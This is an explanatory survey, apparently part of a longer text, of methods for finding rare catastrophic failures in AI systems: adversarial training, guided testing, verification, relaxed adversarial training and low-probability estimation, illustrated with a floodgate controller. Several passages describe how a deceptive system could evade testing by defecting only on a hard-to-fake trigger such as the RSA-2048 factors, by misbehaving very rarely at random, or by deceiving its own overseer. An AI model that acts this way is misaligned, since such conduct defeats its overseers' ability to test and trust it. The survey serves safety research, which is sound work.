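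Cohen and Hutter note that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when they see one, even though it is so complicated that they would never stumble into it themselves. This is a good reason to have the mentor demonstrate actions and not merely watch for mistakes, which is what the person guarding AIXI against the anvil would have to do. Demonstrations don't help if the ordinary way of doing things causes the disaster.

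The agent must also recognize when to ask for help. The algorithms that test for unfamiliarity need exact distances between situations, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. A plausible measure of distance can easily fail. For example, if the weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones had used a familiarity test based on pressure alone, the test might have classed a Category 5 cyclone as familiar, because the training data included low pressures from mid-latitude storms. A better measure would have to reflect where a storm gets its energy, and somebody would have to know that this matters.

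An embedded agent's measure of familiarity is part of the agent, so it can fail too. If Emmy has learned the measure from ordinary days, its errors on the rare dangerous ones will barely affect its average performance. A part of Emmy with its own goal could cause a worse problem by learning which dangerous proposals the measure rates as familiar. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about an agent that finds loopholes in its guardrail. Emmy's engineers would then want to find the dangerous proposals that look familiar before Emmy does.

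## Searching for catastrophic cases in advance

An engineer who wants to know whether Emmy's floodgate routine could ever flood the town can test it on simulated storms instead of waiting for a dangerous real one. She can then train it on the storms it handles disastrously. Failures in simulation harm no one, so the routine can fail as often as training requires, but there are far more possible storms than she can try.

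### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano described a model of this approach, which he called learning with catastrophes. An agent goes through a series of episodes, such as days at the floodgate. Each episode yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A catastrophe oracle judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a simple system, the oracle could be a quality inspector who reads the transcripts.

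The oracle can judge any transcript, including an invented one, so training can begin before the agent has operated a real gate. An inspector has no time to review each decision during a real episode, so the oracle finishes its work before the episode begins. A mentor, by contrast, has to be available throughout deployment.

Christiano measures success by the probability of a catastrophe in a real episode and the reward the agent earns when no catastrophe occurs. He compares that reward with what the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision would earn, so the agent doesn't have to match policies that earn more by taking terrible risks.

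An inspector may miss a powerful system's most harmful actions if they look harmless. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training. Even this team can only warn of dangers it understands.

### Checking every environment

Before each real episode, Christiano's procedure "hardens" the agent:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and have the oracle judge each transcript.
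2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, begin the real episode.

This process must end if the agent is a competent learner. Each return to step 1 gives the agent another example of what to avoid, and it needs only a limited number of examples to learn the best catastrophe-free policy. The number of returns is at most the number of examples it needs plus the number of real episodes. An agent that needs 500 examples and works for 365 one-day episodes would return at most 865 times.

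Step 1 makes the procedure impractical, because the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If the river gauge shows one of ten levels each hour, a day has 10<sup>24</sup> possible sequences of readings. A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need about 32 million years, and adding one more hour of readings would multiply that time by ten.

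### Bad decisions and bad luck

The procedure also relies on Christiano's assumption that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. One commenter objected that no such policy can exist if the oracle evaluates only outcomes and nature can do anything a computer could simulate. For every outcome the oracle labels catastrophic, some environment would then produce it regardless of what the agent does. For example, a 20-metre flood may drown the town whether the gate is open or shut. The search would find this flood every time, but the agent could learn nothing useful from it.

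One solution is to limit what nature can do. The other is to have the oracle judge the agent's decisions as well as the outcome, which Christiano's description of the oracle already requires. The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people have a right to expect the agent to cope with them.

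The commenter suspected that judging decisions would amount to asking whether the agent's actions would knowably cause harm. An agent could then pass every test and still cause a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. The plausibility condition also requires somebody to decide which observations are plausible. A judge who has never heard of a Category 5 storm might dismiss one as unrealistic, and the routine would never have to train on it.

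### Letting an adversary do the search

Christiano's practical alternative is to train an adversary that takes nature's place in choosing what the agent observes. The agent chooses its actions, and the adversary wins if the oracle labels the resulting transcript catastrophic. Each winning transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1. When the adversary loses, it receives −1. The agent begins a real episode only after the adversary has lost N games in a row. This is a form of adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a system fail and trains the system on them.

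The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, nature can't either. But surviving N games doesn't prove that the adversary can't cause one, since an agent that sometimes loses can survive all N by luck. More games would show more about how the agent does against this adversary, but not about how it would handle storms the adversary never produces. Christiano saw serious problems with the method and didn't think it could work on its own.

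An adversary with a rough idea of where to look can still be very useful. *Online Learning 2* describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents that can fail harmlessly during an exploration phase. The learner draws test cases from a guess about which cases are dangerous, rather than as often as they would occur in deployment. The guess needs only a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every dangerous case at least a known fraction of the probability a perfect guess would give it.

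Suppose a routine fails in one case out of a million. Random testing needs about 3 million cases for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. Testers can instead draw cases from a guess about which ones are dangerous. If the guess gives every dangerous case at least a hundredth of its proper share, at least one in 100 cases drawn from it will be a failure on average, and about 300 cases are enough, however rare the failures are.

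However, the guess must contain a grain of truth for every policy the learner might consider, and *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that this may be very hard to achieve. If the guess leaves out frozen gates, cases drawn from it will never show how the routine handles one. Taylor's proposal also assumes that failures during exploration do no harm, which would be false for an AI system that could escape its simulation.

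### Learning where weaker agents fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found a way to make such guesses from data. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes.

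A learning system cannot learn what failures have in common from so few examples. But the agent had fallen far more often earlier in training, and the researchers already had those records. They used them to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

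| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search (including training the network) | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The episode counts are medians over five agents of each kind. Random testing would have needed more episodes than were used in all of training to have a 95 percent chance of finding one humanoid fall.

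The network only has to identify which positions are the most dangerous, so its estimates of how often the finished agent fails can be wrong. If a position on one leg is ten times as risky as one on two legs, for both clumsy and skilled agents, the network points the tester to the right place even if it overstates both risks a thousandfold.

Guided testing also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never fell, so there was no way to tell which of these was best. Choosing with guided testing was more than three times as reliable.

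A simpler method was less dependable. It retried every starting position from which the agent had failed in training, and usually found a humanoid failure after about 10,000 episodes. But it found no failures for one of the agents, which had learned to handle all of those positions and still failed from others.

The search used only starting positions like those the agents had met in training, so the results don't cover distribution shift. It also relied on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient when this assumption fails. It could fail for a floodgate routine with its own goal. Early versions might fail because they misread fast-rising water, while the finished version opens the gate on purpose on a calm night when nobody is watching. A tester guided by records of the early failures would then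 check nights with fast-rising water instead of calm ones.

### The injury classifier

A computer can easily tell whether a simulated body has fallen over. Most catastrophes are harder to define, so the research organisation Redwood Research chose a task that people had to judge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. A sentence counted as a catastrophe if it introduced an injury to any character. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that a proposed sentence did this. The system kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one.

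The original classifier was trained on 166,210 passages that paid contractors had labelled. The team then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. First, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier classified as harmless. Then the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and contractors checked the results. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's estimate and suggested replacements that would lower it. The attacks produced about 19,000 new examples. The team removed the same number of ordinary passages from the training data so that any improvement would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

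Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The 44-minute figure is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the examples that had fooled earlier versions. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the training had fixed old errors without introducing many new ones.

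Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 were injurious, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. The team kept misses this low largely by rejecting anything the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being injurious. This threw out about a quarter of the harmless sentences but hardly affected how readers rated the stories. With so few misses, even a test this large could not have shown whether adversarial training had halved the failure rate.

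In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood's team said it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent and let the sentence through.

The team had several explanations. It had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had died the day before, and the training data contained few blatant ones. The classifier was also a small model, and it had not even learned to recognise the examples from the tool. At a threshold of 50 percent, it labelled more than 99 percent of a held-out set of these examples harmless, although most were injurious.

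Most worryingly, much of the measured improvement may have come from recognising the style of the attacks. Text from the tool often reads oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd text without getting any better at identifying injuries. Similarly, if invented storms all share some unrealistic feature, a routine may learn to take precautions whenever that feature appears. Better models don't remove this problem, because recent language models can often distinguish tests from real use.

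The team proposed retraining the classifier after many small batches of attacks. Once it rejected everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write examples indistinguishable from ordinary text, and the classifier could then improve only by learning to recognise injuries. The team also wanted future research to use tasks in which only a capable system could cause a catastrophe. Its own classifier had failed through incompetence, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. Using a larger model might have fixed much of the problem without anyone learning how to prevent malign failures.

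Highly capable systems can still be easy to attack. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that even game-playing systems far better than any human, such as AlphaZero, were highly vulnerable to adversaries. It warns that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind average performance.

Redwood's experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, since the team thought it had made avoidable mistakes. But it shows how misleading a measure of success can be. Contractors needed twice as long to find a failure after adversarial training, but they could still find a blatant one in less than an hour.

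### Why nature finds what a search misses

Christiano illustrates the limits of search by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2<sup>N</sup> seconds. The first takes two seconds, the tenth about 17 minutes, and the 25th more than a year. A year-long search finds 23 failures. A search 3,100 times as fast, which is the improvement Uesato and colleagues achieved on the humanoid, finds 35 in the same time.

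If a million copies of the system then run for a year, and each comes across failures as fast as the original search did, they will find 43, including eight that the faster search missed. The formula is only an illustration, and real deployed systems may come across failures more slowly because they aren't searching for them. But the world is much larger and more varied than any training process, and Christiano thinks it inevitably contains many types of failure that the search can't find.

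A system that is trying to hide its failures can be much harder to catch. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes two ways a deceptive system could escape detection. It could wait for a clear sign that it is in deployment. If it can't tell training from deployment, it could misbehave at random, but extremely rarely. A system that misbehaves once in a million cases has a 90 percent chance of passing 100,000 training cases without a failure, but is almost certain to fail in 10 million cases of real use.

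An agent that waits for a sign can choose one that is easy to recognise but almost impossible to fake. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had published the primes when Christiano proposed the example, although somebody probably will one day. A floodgate routine could open the gate only when it receives them. It can check them by multiplying them together, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. To set off the failure in a test, the adversary would have to find the primes itself, which no one else has managed.

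The AXRP interview quotes a similar example from Redwood, in which a model misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, turns its input into a string starting with 80 zeros. The only known way to find such an input is to try about 10<sup>24</sup> of them. Ordinary inputs would trigger the misbehavior at the same rate, about once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases, so even a very large deployment would hardly ever encounter it by chance. RSA-2048 is the better example because if one person factored it, every copy of the system could be shown the primes at once.

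The problem can arise even if nobody plans such a trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests the date as a simple trigger, since a model trained on web pages could learn that later dates mean it is no longer in training. An adversary can put next year's date on a test input but can't include the news that a real page from next year would contain.

### Proving that no failure exists

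Verification tries to prove that a system behaves well on every possible input, so nobody has to search for the catastrophic ones. Such a proof would cover an input containing the factors of RSA-2048 without anybody having to find them. Christiano sees the main obstacles as the complexity of the system and the need for an exact definition of bad behaviour, called a specification.

The simplest proof lists every possible input and confirms that each is safe, but it is as long as the exhaustive search. To shorten it, verifiers let the adversary set a program's internal numbers directly, even to combinations that no input could produce. Suppose a routine opens the gate only if the difference between two of its internal numbers exceeds 2, and each number always lies between 0 and 1. Even an adversary that could set both numbers freely within that range could produce a difference of at most 1,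 so the gate stays shut, and the proof takes one line.

This method can produce false alarms. Suppose the gate opens at a difference of 0.5 instead. The imaginary adversary can open it, but in the real network the two numbers may always rise and fall together, with a difference that never exceeds 0.1. The routine would then be safe, but this method couldn't prove it. Engineers can try to train a network to be easy to verify, and Christiano thinks the complexity may be manageable if the property is easy to satisfy with a wide margin.

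The specification is the harder obstacle. "Never print a 0" is exact, but nobody can write a formula for a catastrophic decision at a floodgate, let alone for every catastrophe a general AI system could cause. Shah considered this problem close to fatal. He pointed out that most verification methods require fast, unlimited access to the specification, which here is the judgement of an expensive human or AI overseer. He expected verification to need orders of magnitude more of these judgements than training does, and the ratio to grow in more complex environments.

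Christiano replied that this need not always be true. If almost any model could be made safe with a small change, but the job uses nearly all of the model's capacity, verifying safety might add little to the compute needed for training. He also suggested training a slow but accurate model of the overseer and using that as the specification. This moves the problem to the model of the overseer, which could be wrong about the same rare cases, but that model can take hours over each answer because it isn't needed while the river is rising. His third suggestion was to drop the written specification and adapt the oracle so that it can judge the impossible situations that verifiers allow the adversary to create. Christiano thought that none of these ideas was sufficient alone.

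### Describing a failure without producing it

In relaxed adversarial training, another of Christiano's proposals, the adversary only has to describe an input on which the system fails, not produce one. For the floodgate, the description could be "a message that contains the prime factors of RSA-2048." An overseer then judges how the routine would behave if such a message arrived, and training penalizes the routine if the overseer judges that behavior to be bad.

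The descriptions must not be too broad. "Any situation that would make the routine want to flood the town" would rule out every routine, because it builds the bad behaviour into the situation. Christiano wanted rules that exclude such descriptions but still make it easy for the adversary to find a real failure.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces the strict rules with probabilities. The overseer estimates how likely a description is to come true in deployment and how likely the system is to misbehave if it does. The penalty depends on the highest product of these two probabilities that the adversary can find. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will publish the factors while the routine is in use, and a 30 percent chance that the routine would then open the gate, the product is 0.3 percent. An absurdly broad description does no harm because the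 overseer can give it a very low probability.

This makes the adversary's job much easier, but the overseer then has to judge how the system would behave in a situation that nobody can create. It can't run a test, so it has to examine the system's workings. If the overseer can see that the routine multiplies pairs of numbers in its messages and compares the result with RSA-2048, it doesn't need the factors to know that something is wrong. The proposal therefore depends on transparency, the ability to understand how a network works. The overseer would have to know what the system's decisions depend on and what goal it is pursuing.

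*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists three ways to make networks easier to understand. Engineers can develop better tools for inspecting finished networks, reward a network during training for being easy to understand, or build it from separate parts, such as one that predicts the world and another that holds the goal. Rewarding a network for being easy to understand carries the danger Christiano saw in training away suspicious signs. Shah's objection that inspection may not reveal every failure applies to all three methods.

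That objection is less serious because the overseer starts out uncertain and stays uncertain about any part of the system it can't understand. The adversary can get a routine penalized by raising a reasonable doubt about its safety, without proving that it would flood the town, so being hard to understand doesn't help a deceptive routine.

But a harmless routine also fails if it is too obscure for the overseer to understand. The scheme can succeed only if there is a system that does the job well, is safe, is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident that it is safe, and is reasonably easy to find. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats this as the most critical condition, and nobody knows whether large neural networks can meet it.

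The overseer can itself cause trouble. In this scheme, the overseer is the system in training, helped by people, because there may be no other judge clever enough. A deceptive system would then be judging itself. One remedy is to use an older version that people still trust. If it finds a fault, it can check the version saved halfway through training, then the one halfway through the half in which the fault must have appeared, and so on. With 1,024 saved versions, this takes only about ten checks, and engineers can resume training from just before the fault began. This works only if the system can't learn to deceive its older self between inspections.

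The overseer also needs a good idea of what deployment will be like to judge how likely a described situation is to occur. If the overseer and the system are the same model, that knowledge would help a deceptive system tell when its training is over.

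## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Relaxed adversarial training needs somebody to judge how likely a system is to misbehave on inputs that nobody can produce. Low probability estimation turns this into a mathematical problem. It involves a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which is a program that returns 1 if it considers the model's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

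P<sub>x∼D</sub>[C(M(x)) = 1],

the probability that an input drawn from D leads to a catastrophic output.

A million tests without a catastrophe can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a team of testers also defines a distribution of inputs. Their procedure may have a small chance of producing a catastrophic input even if it never has, and estimating that chance would be more informative than knowing only that they found none.

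### Telling a deceptive system from a harmless one

ARC's main example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything like a doomsday device. Suppose one such assistant is harmless and another is deceptive. The deceptive one mistakes a test for real use only once in a trillion tests. After a billion tests, there is a 99.9 percent chance that it has made no mistakes and that its test record looks the same as the harmless assistant's.

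The two assistants still have very different probabilities of failure. A doomsday device is so complicated that a harmless assistant would practically never design one by accident. If its probability of doing so is 10<sup>−40</sup>, even an estimate wrong by a factor of a million would distinguish the two assistants. The engineer only needs to notice that one of them would cause harm deliberately under some conditions.

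The argument is weaker for catastrophes that a simple action can cause. A floodgate routine can flood a town with one wrong movement, so an honest routine with a faulty gauge may well fail more often than a deceptive one.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a floodgate routine fails only when all three of its gauges are frozen, and each gauge freezes independently with probability 1 in 100. The routine then fails once in a million cases, and a tester needs about 100 million random cases to see 100 failures.

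Importance sampling draws the cases from a different distribution and corrects for the difference. If the tester simulates each gauge as frozen half the time, all three are frozen in one case in eight, so 800 cases contain about 100 failures. Failures are then 125,000 times as common as in reality, so she counts each one as 1/125,000 of a failure. Her estimate is 100/125,000 divided by 800, or one in a million.

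In general, she weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of case x under the original and new distributions. The estimate is right on average as long as the new distribution gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

A procedure that is right on average can still be far off when the tester runs it only once. Suppose the routine also fails whenever a certain message arrives, which happens once in 100,000 cases, and the new distribution doesn't make the message more common. There is a 99 percent chance that none of the 800 cases contains it. The estimate will then be about eleven times too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results. Importance sampling efficiently measures failures that the tester knows how to find, but it can't measure the others.

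### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation is a way to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output.

One method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each set of activations from near the end of the network into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It can therefore combine the first part from one input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the rare output occurs only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 cases. The real samples would contain about 6.5 unusual examples of each part, but probably no sample in which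 both are unusual. The artificial samples would contain about 43 such pairs, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million.

If the parts aren't independent, the estimate is biased however many samples the tester collects. The method also doesn't help when only one of the parts matters.

### A first comparison

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared these approaches on three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers had one, two and four layers, and each read a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicted the next one. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. The inputs came from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and pieces of Python code, and each token was independent of the others.

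The researchers found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. In nearly every case, they then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs of the model, so even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

The first of the two importance-sampling methods chose input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, and treated each position in the text separately. The second took a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score, so it could also exploit combinations of tokens. The two extrapolation methods were quadratic logit decomposition and a simple baseline that roughly fitted a bell curve to the gap between the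 target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so it still penalizes errors in tiny probabilities, which barely affect squared error. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

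| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents random sampling, which would almost always return zero. Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than both extrapolation methods. The random walk did best on the two larger models, probably because these depend more on combinations of tokens. Its loss was 1.48, the same as if its estimates were always about four times too low or always about eleven times too high. Estimates this imprecise are still useful when the true values differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

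Many more samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, and it still performed worse than importance sampling. The method's assumption of independence was therefore the cause.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling must fail in some cases. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that the scrambling function SHA-256 turns into a randomly chosen string of 256 zeros and ones, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. But the function's output behaves like 256 coin flips, so the probability is 2<sup>−256</sup>, or about 10<sup>−77</sup>. Extrapolation could also be more useful for making a model safer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding failures and training on them, as adversarial training does. Lowering an estimate that doesn't rely on examples might remove failures that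 nobody has found.

### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC has proposed a more ambitious form of extrapolation, which treats the model and the detector as one network. It starts with the distribution of inputs, estimates the distribution of the first layer's activations, uses that estimate to do the same for the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the detector's output. It never runs the network on an actual input.

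The simplest version describes every layer by a many-dimensional bell curve with the right averages and correlations. This can give badly wrong probabilities for extreme values. Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. If the input to such a unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. Under a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, the chance of an output above 3 would be about 1 in 240,000, but the true chance is 1 in 740.

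Another version treats the activations as a sum of features that are each active or inactive independently of the others. ARC gives the example of a detector that raises the alarm only if an action is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature makes an action extreme in each direction, and each feature is active 1 percent of the time, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>.

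That figure is correct only if the features occur independently. If the 20 features always occur together, the probability is 1 percent. Deception would create this sort of dependence, because an assistant that had decided to build a weapon would activate every feature the weapon needs. If it made that decision once in a trillion cases, the estimate of 10<sup>−40</sup> would be too low by a factor of 10<sup>28</sup>.

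ARC's method may also miss the features needed to predict a catastrophe, because it looks for features that describe the overall distribution of activations well. A feature for "lethality" might add almost nothing to that description and still be essential for the prediction. Average loss has the same problem, which the method is supposed to solve. Finding a better objective for choosing features is an open problem.

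ARC itself considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it does not keep track of how a network computed a value. Suppose one layer applies a complicated yes-or-no function to the input, and the next layer applies the same function again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but if the function is too complicated for the method to analyze, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match.

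The other flaw appears when the method cannot determine whether a failure exists. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of N possible inputs is catastrophic and a 50 percent chance that none is, and no practical calculation can settle which. A reasonable estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N). If the method allows only patterns of activations that some real input would produce, it can't produce this estimate without first finding the catastrophic input. If it also allows patterns that no input could produce, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate meaningless. ARC therefore suspects that good estimates will have to come from summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, that need not fit any actual distribution.

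### Random networks without sampling

By 2024, ARC had not beaten importance sampling with methods of this kind. Its clearest success so far is on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. They set the connection strengths at random and assumed that the inputs follow a bell curve.

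The method carries numbers called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and correlations. Higher cumulants describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve, which the simple calculation for the ReLU ignored. Tracking more cumulants takes more computing time but gives a more accurate answer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently demanding accuracy target, their best method needs less computing time than random sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, because rarity makes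 sampling harder but doesn't necessarily make this kind of calculation harder.

However, a network used to control a floodgate would be trained rather than random. ARC had already warned that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Researchers in engineering and physics often split a rare event into stages. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight probabilities of one in ten. They draw 1,000 samples, keep the 100 that come closest to the event, and copy them. They then change the copies at random, rejecting any change that would take a copy further from the event than the farthest of the 100 they kept. After eight rounds, they have an estimate without having to sample anything rarer than one in ten.

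Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this idea to the activations near the end of the network, using the same models and rare tokens as Wu and Hilton. They also replaced the Itakura–Saito loss, which is infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid this problem, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. The new loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it is finite at zero and has a setting α that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes both about equally, and at α = 2 it is nearly the same as the Itakura–Saito loss.

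This choice changed the ranking. At α = 1.5, the new method did better than all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate, and α = 2 penalizes underestimates more heavily. An engineer who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm may reasonably prefer it, even though it is less accurate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a weakness that the earlier adjustment had partly hidden.

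The new method may wrongly count activations that no real text would produce. The reference values for the true probabilities are also uncertain at the lower end. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a sampling error of nearly 50 percent.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also works in stages, but it measures closeness to failure by comparing a case's activations with those of known failures. The researchers applied the method to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6 percent on average, though the reference values were uncertain by about 28 percent. The results apply to a population in which the researchers fixed the share of malicious users in advance, at 1 in 1,000 or more. Because the method needs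 labelled examples of failures, it can estimate how common a known kind of failure is but offers little help with a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Methods from statistical physics

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimated the probabilities of whole passages of text. They estimated how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, would continue a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read.

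Their method starts with one continuation, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. It samples each text x with probability proportional to the original probability times e<sup>−λφ(x)</sup>, where φ(x) is the readability score and λ sets the strength and direction of the preference. The researchers strengthened the preference step by step, then combined all the samples with weights that cancelled its effect.

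Dorman and colleagues could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, while generating roughly the same amount of text, about 400 million tokens. They could also see what the rare texts looked like. Many were highly repetitive, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave some of them a high probability. Doubling the number of steps changed a few of the estimates for the rarest texts by almost as much as the estimates themselves, so the researchers trust these only to the right order of magnitude.

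Readability suits this method because it changes gradually, so the sampler can move towards difficult text in small steps. A detector that answers only yes or no can't guide the sampler this way, and the researchers acknowledge that they would then need a substitute score that rises smoothly as the event gets closer. For a deceptive system, no such score may exist. For example, if a routine runs only when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, an input with half the digits right is no closer to triggering it.

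Parulekar and Liu describe another group of methods, which alter the model so that it produces harmful outputs more often and then reweight the results to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

### Forecasting the worst query

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse to answer a question 9,999 times and give a dangerous answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a question gets a dangerous answer its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each question in a small set and use the results to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

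The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above s often follows a straight line:

ln P(ψ > s) ≈ as + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one question in n exceeds is then s<sub>n</sub> = −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative, and the corresponding probability is p<sub>n</sub> = exp(−exp(−s<sub>n</sub>)). So −ln p<sub>n</sub> shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

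Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst has one of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase:

| Questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
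| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A developer could thus see a serious problem coming although no dangerous answer had appeared in testing.

The researchers tried this on two Claude models and their base versions, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word, so they could measure very small values without sampling.

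The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. Across all settings, though, they were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It gave too low a value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method.

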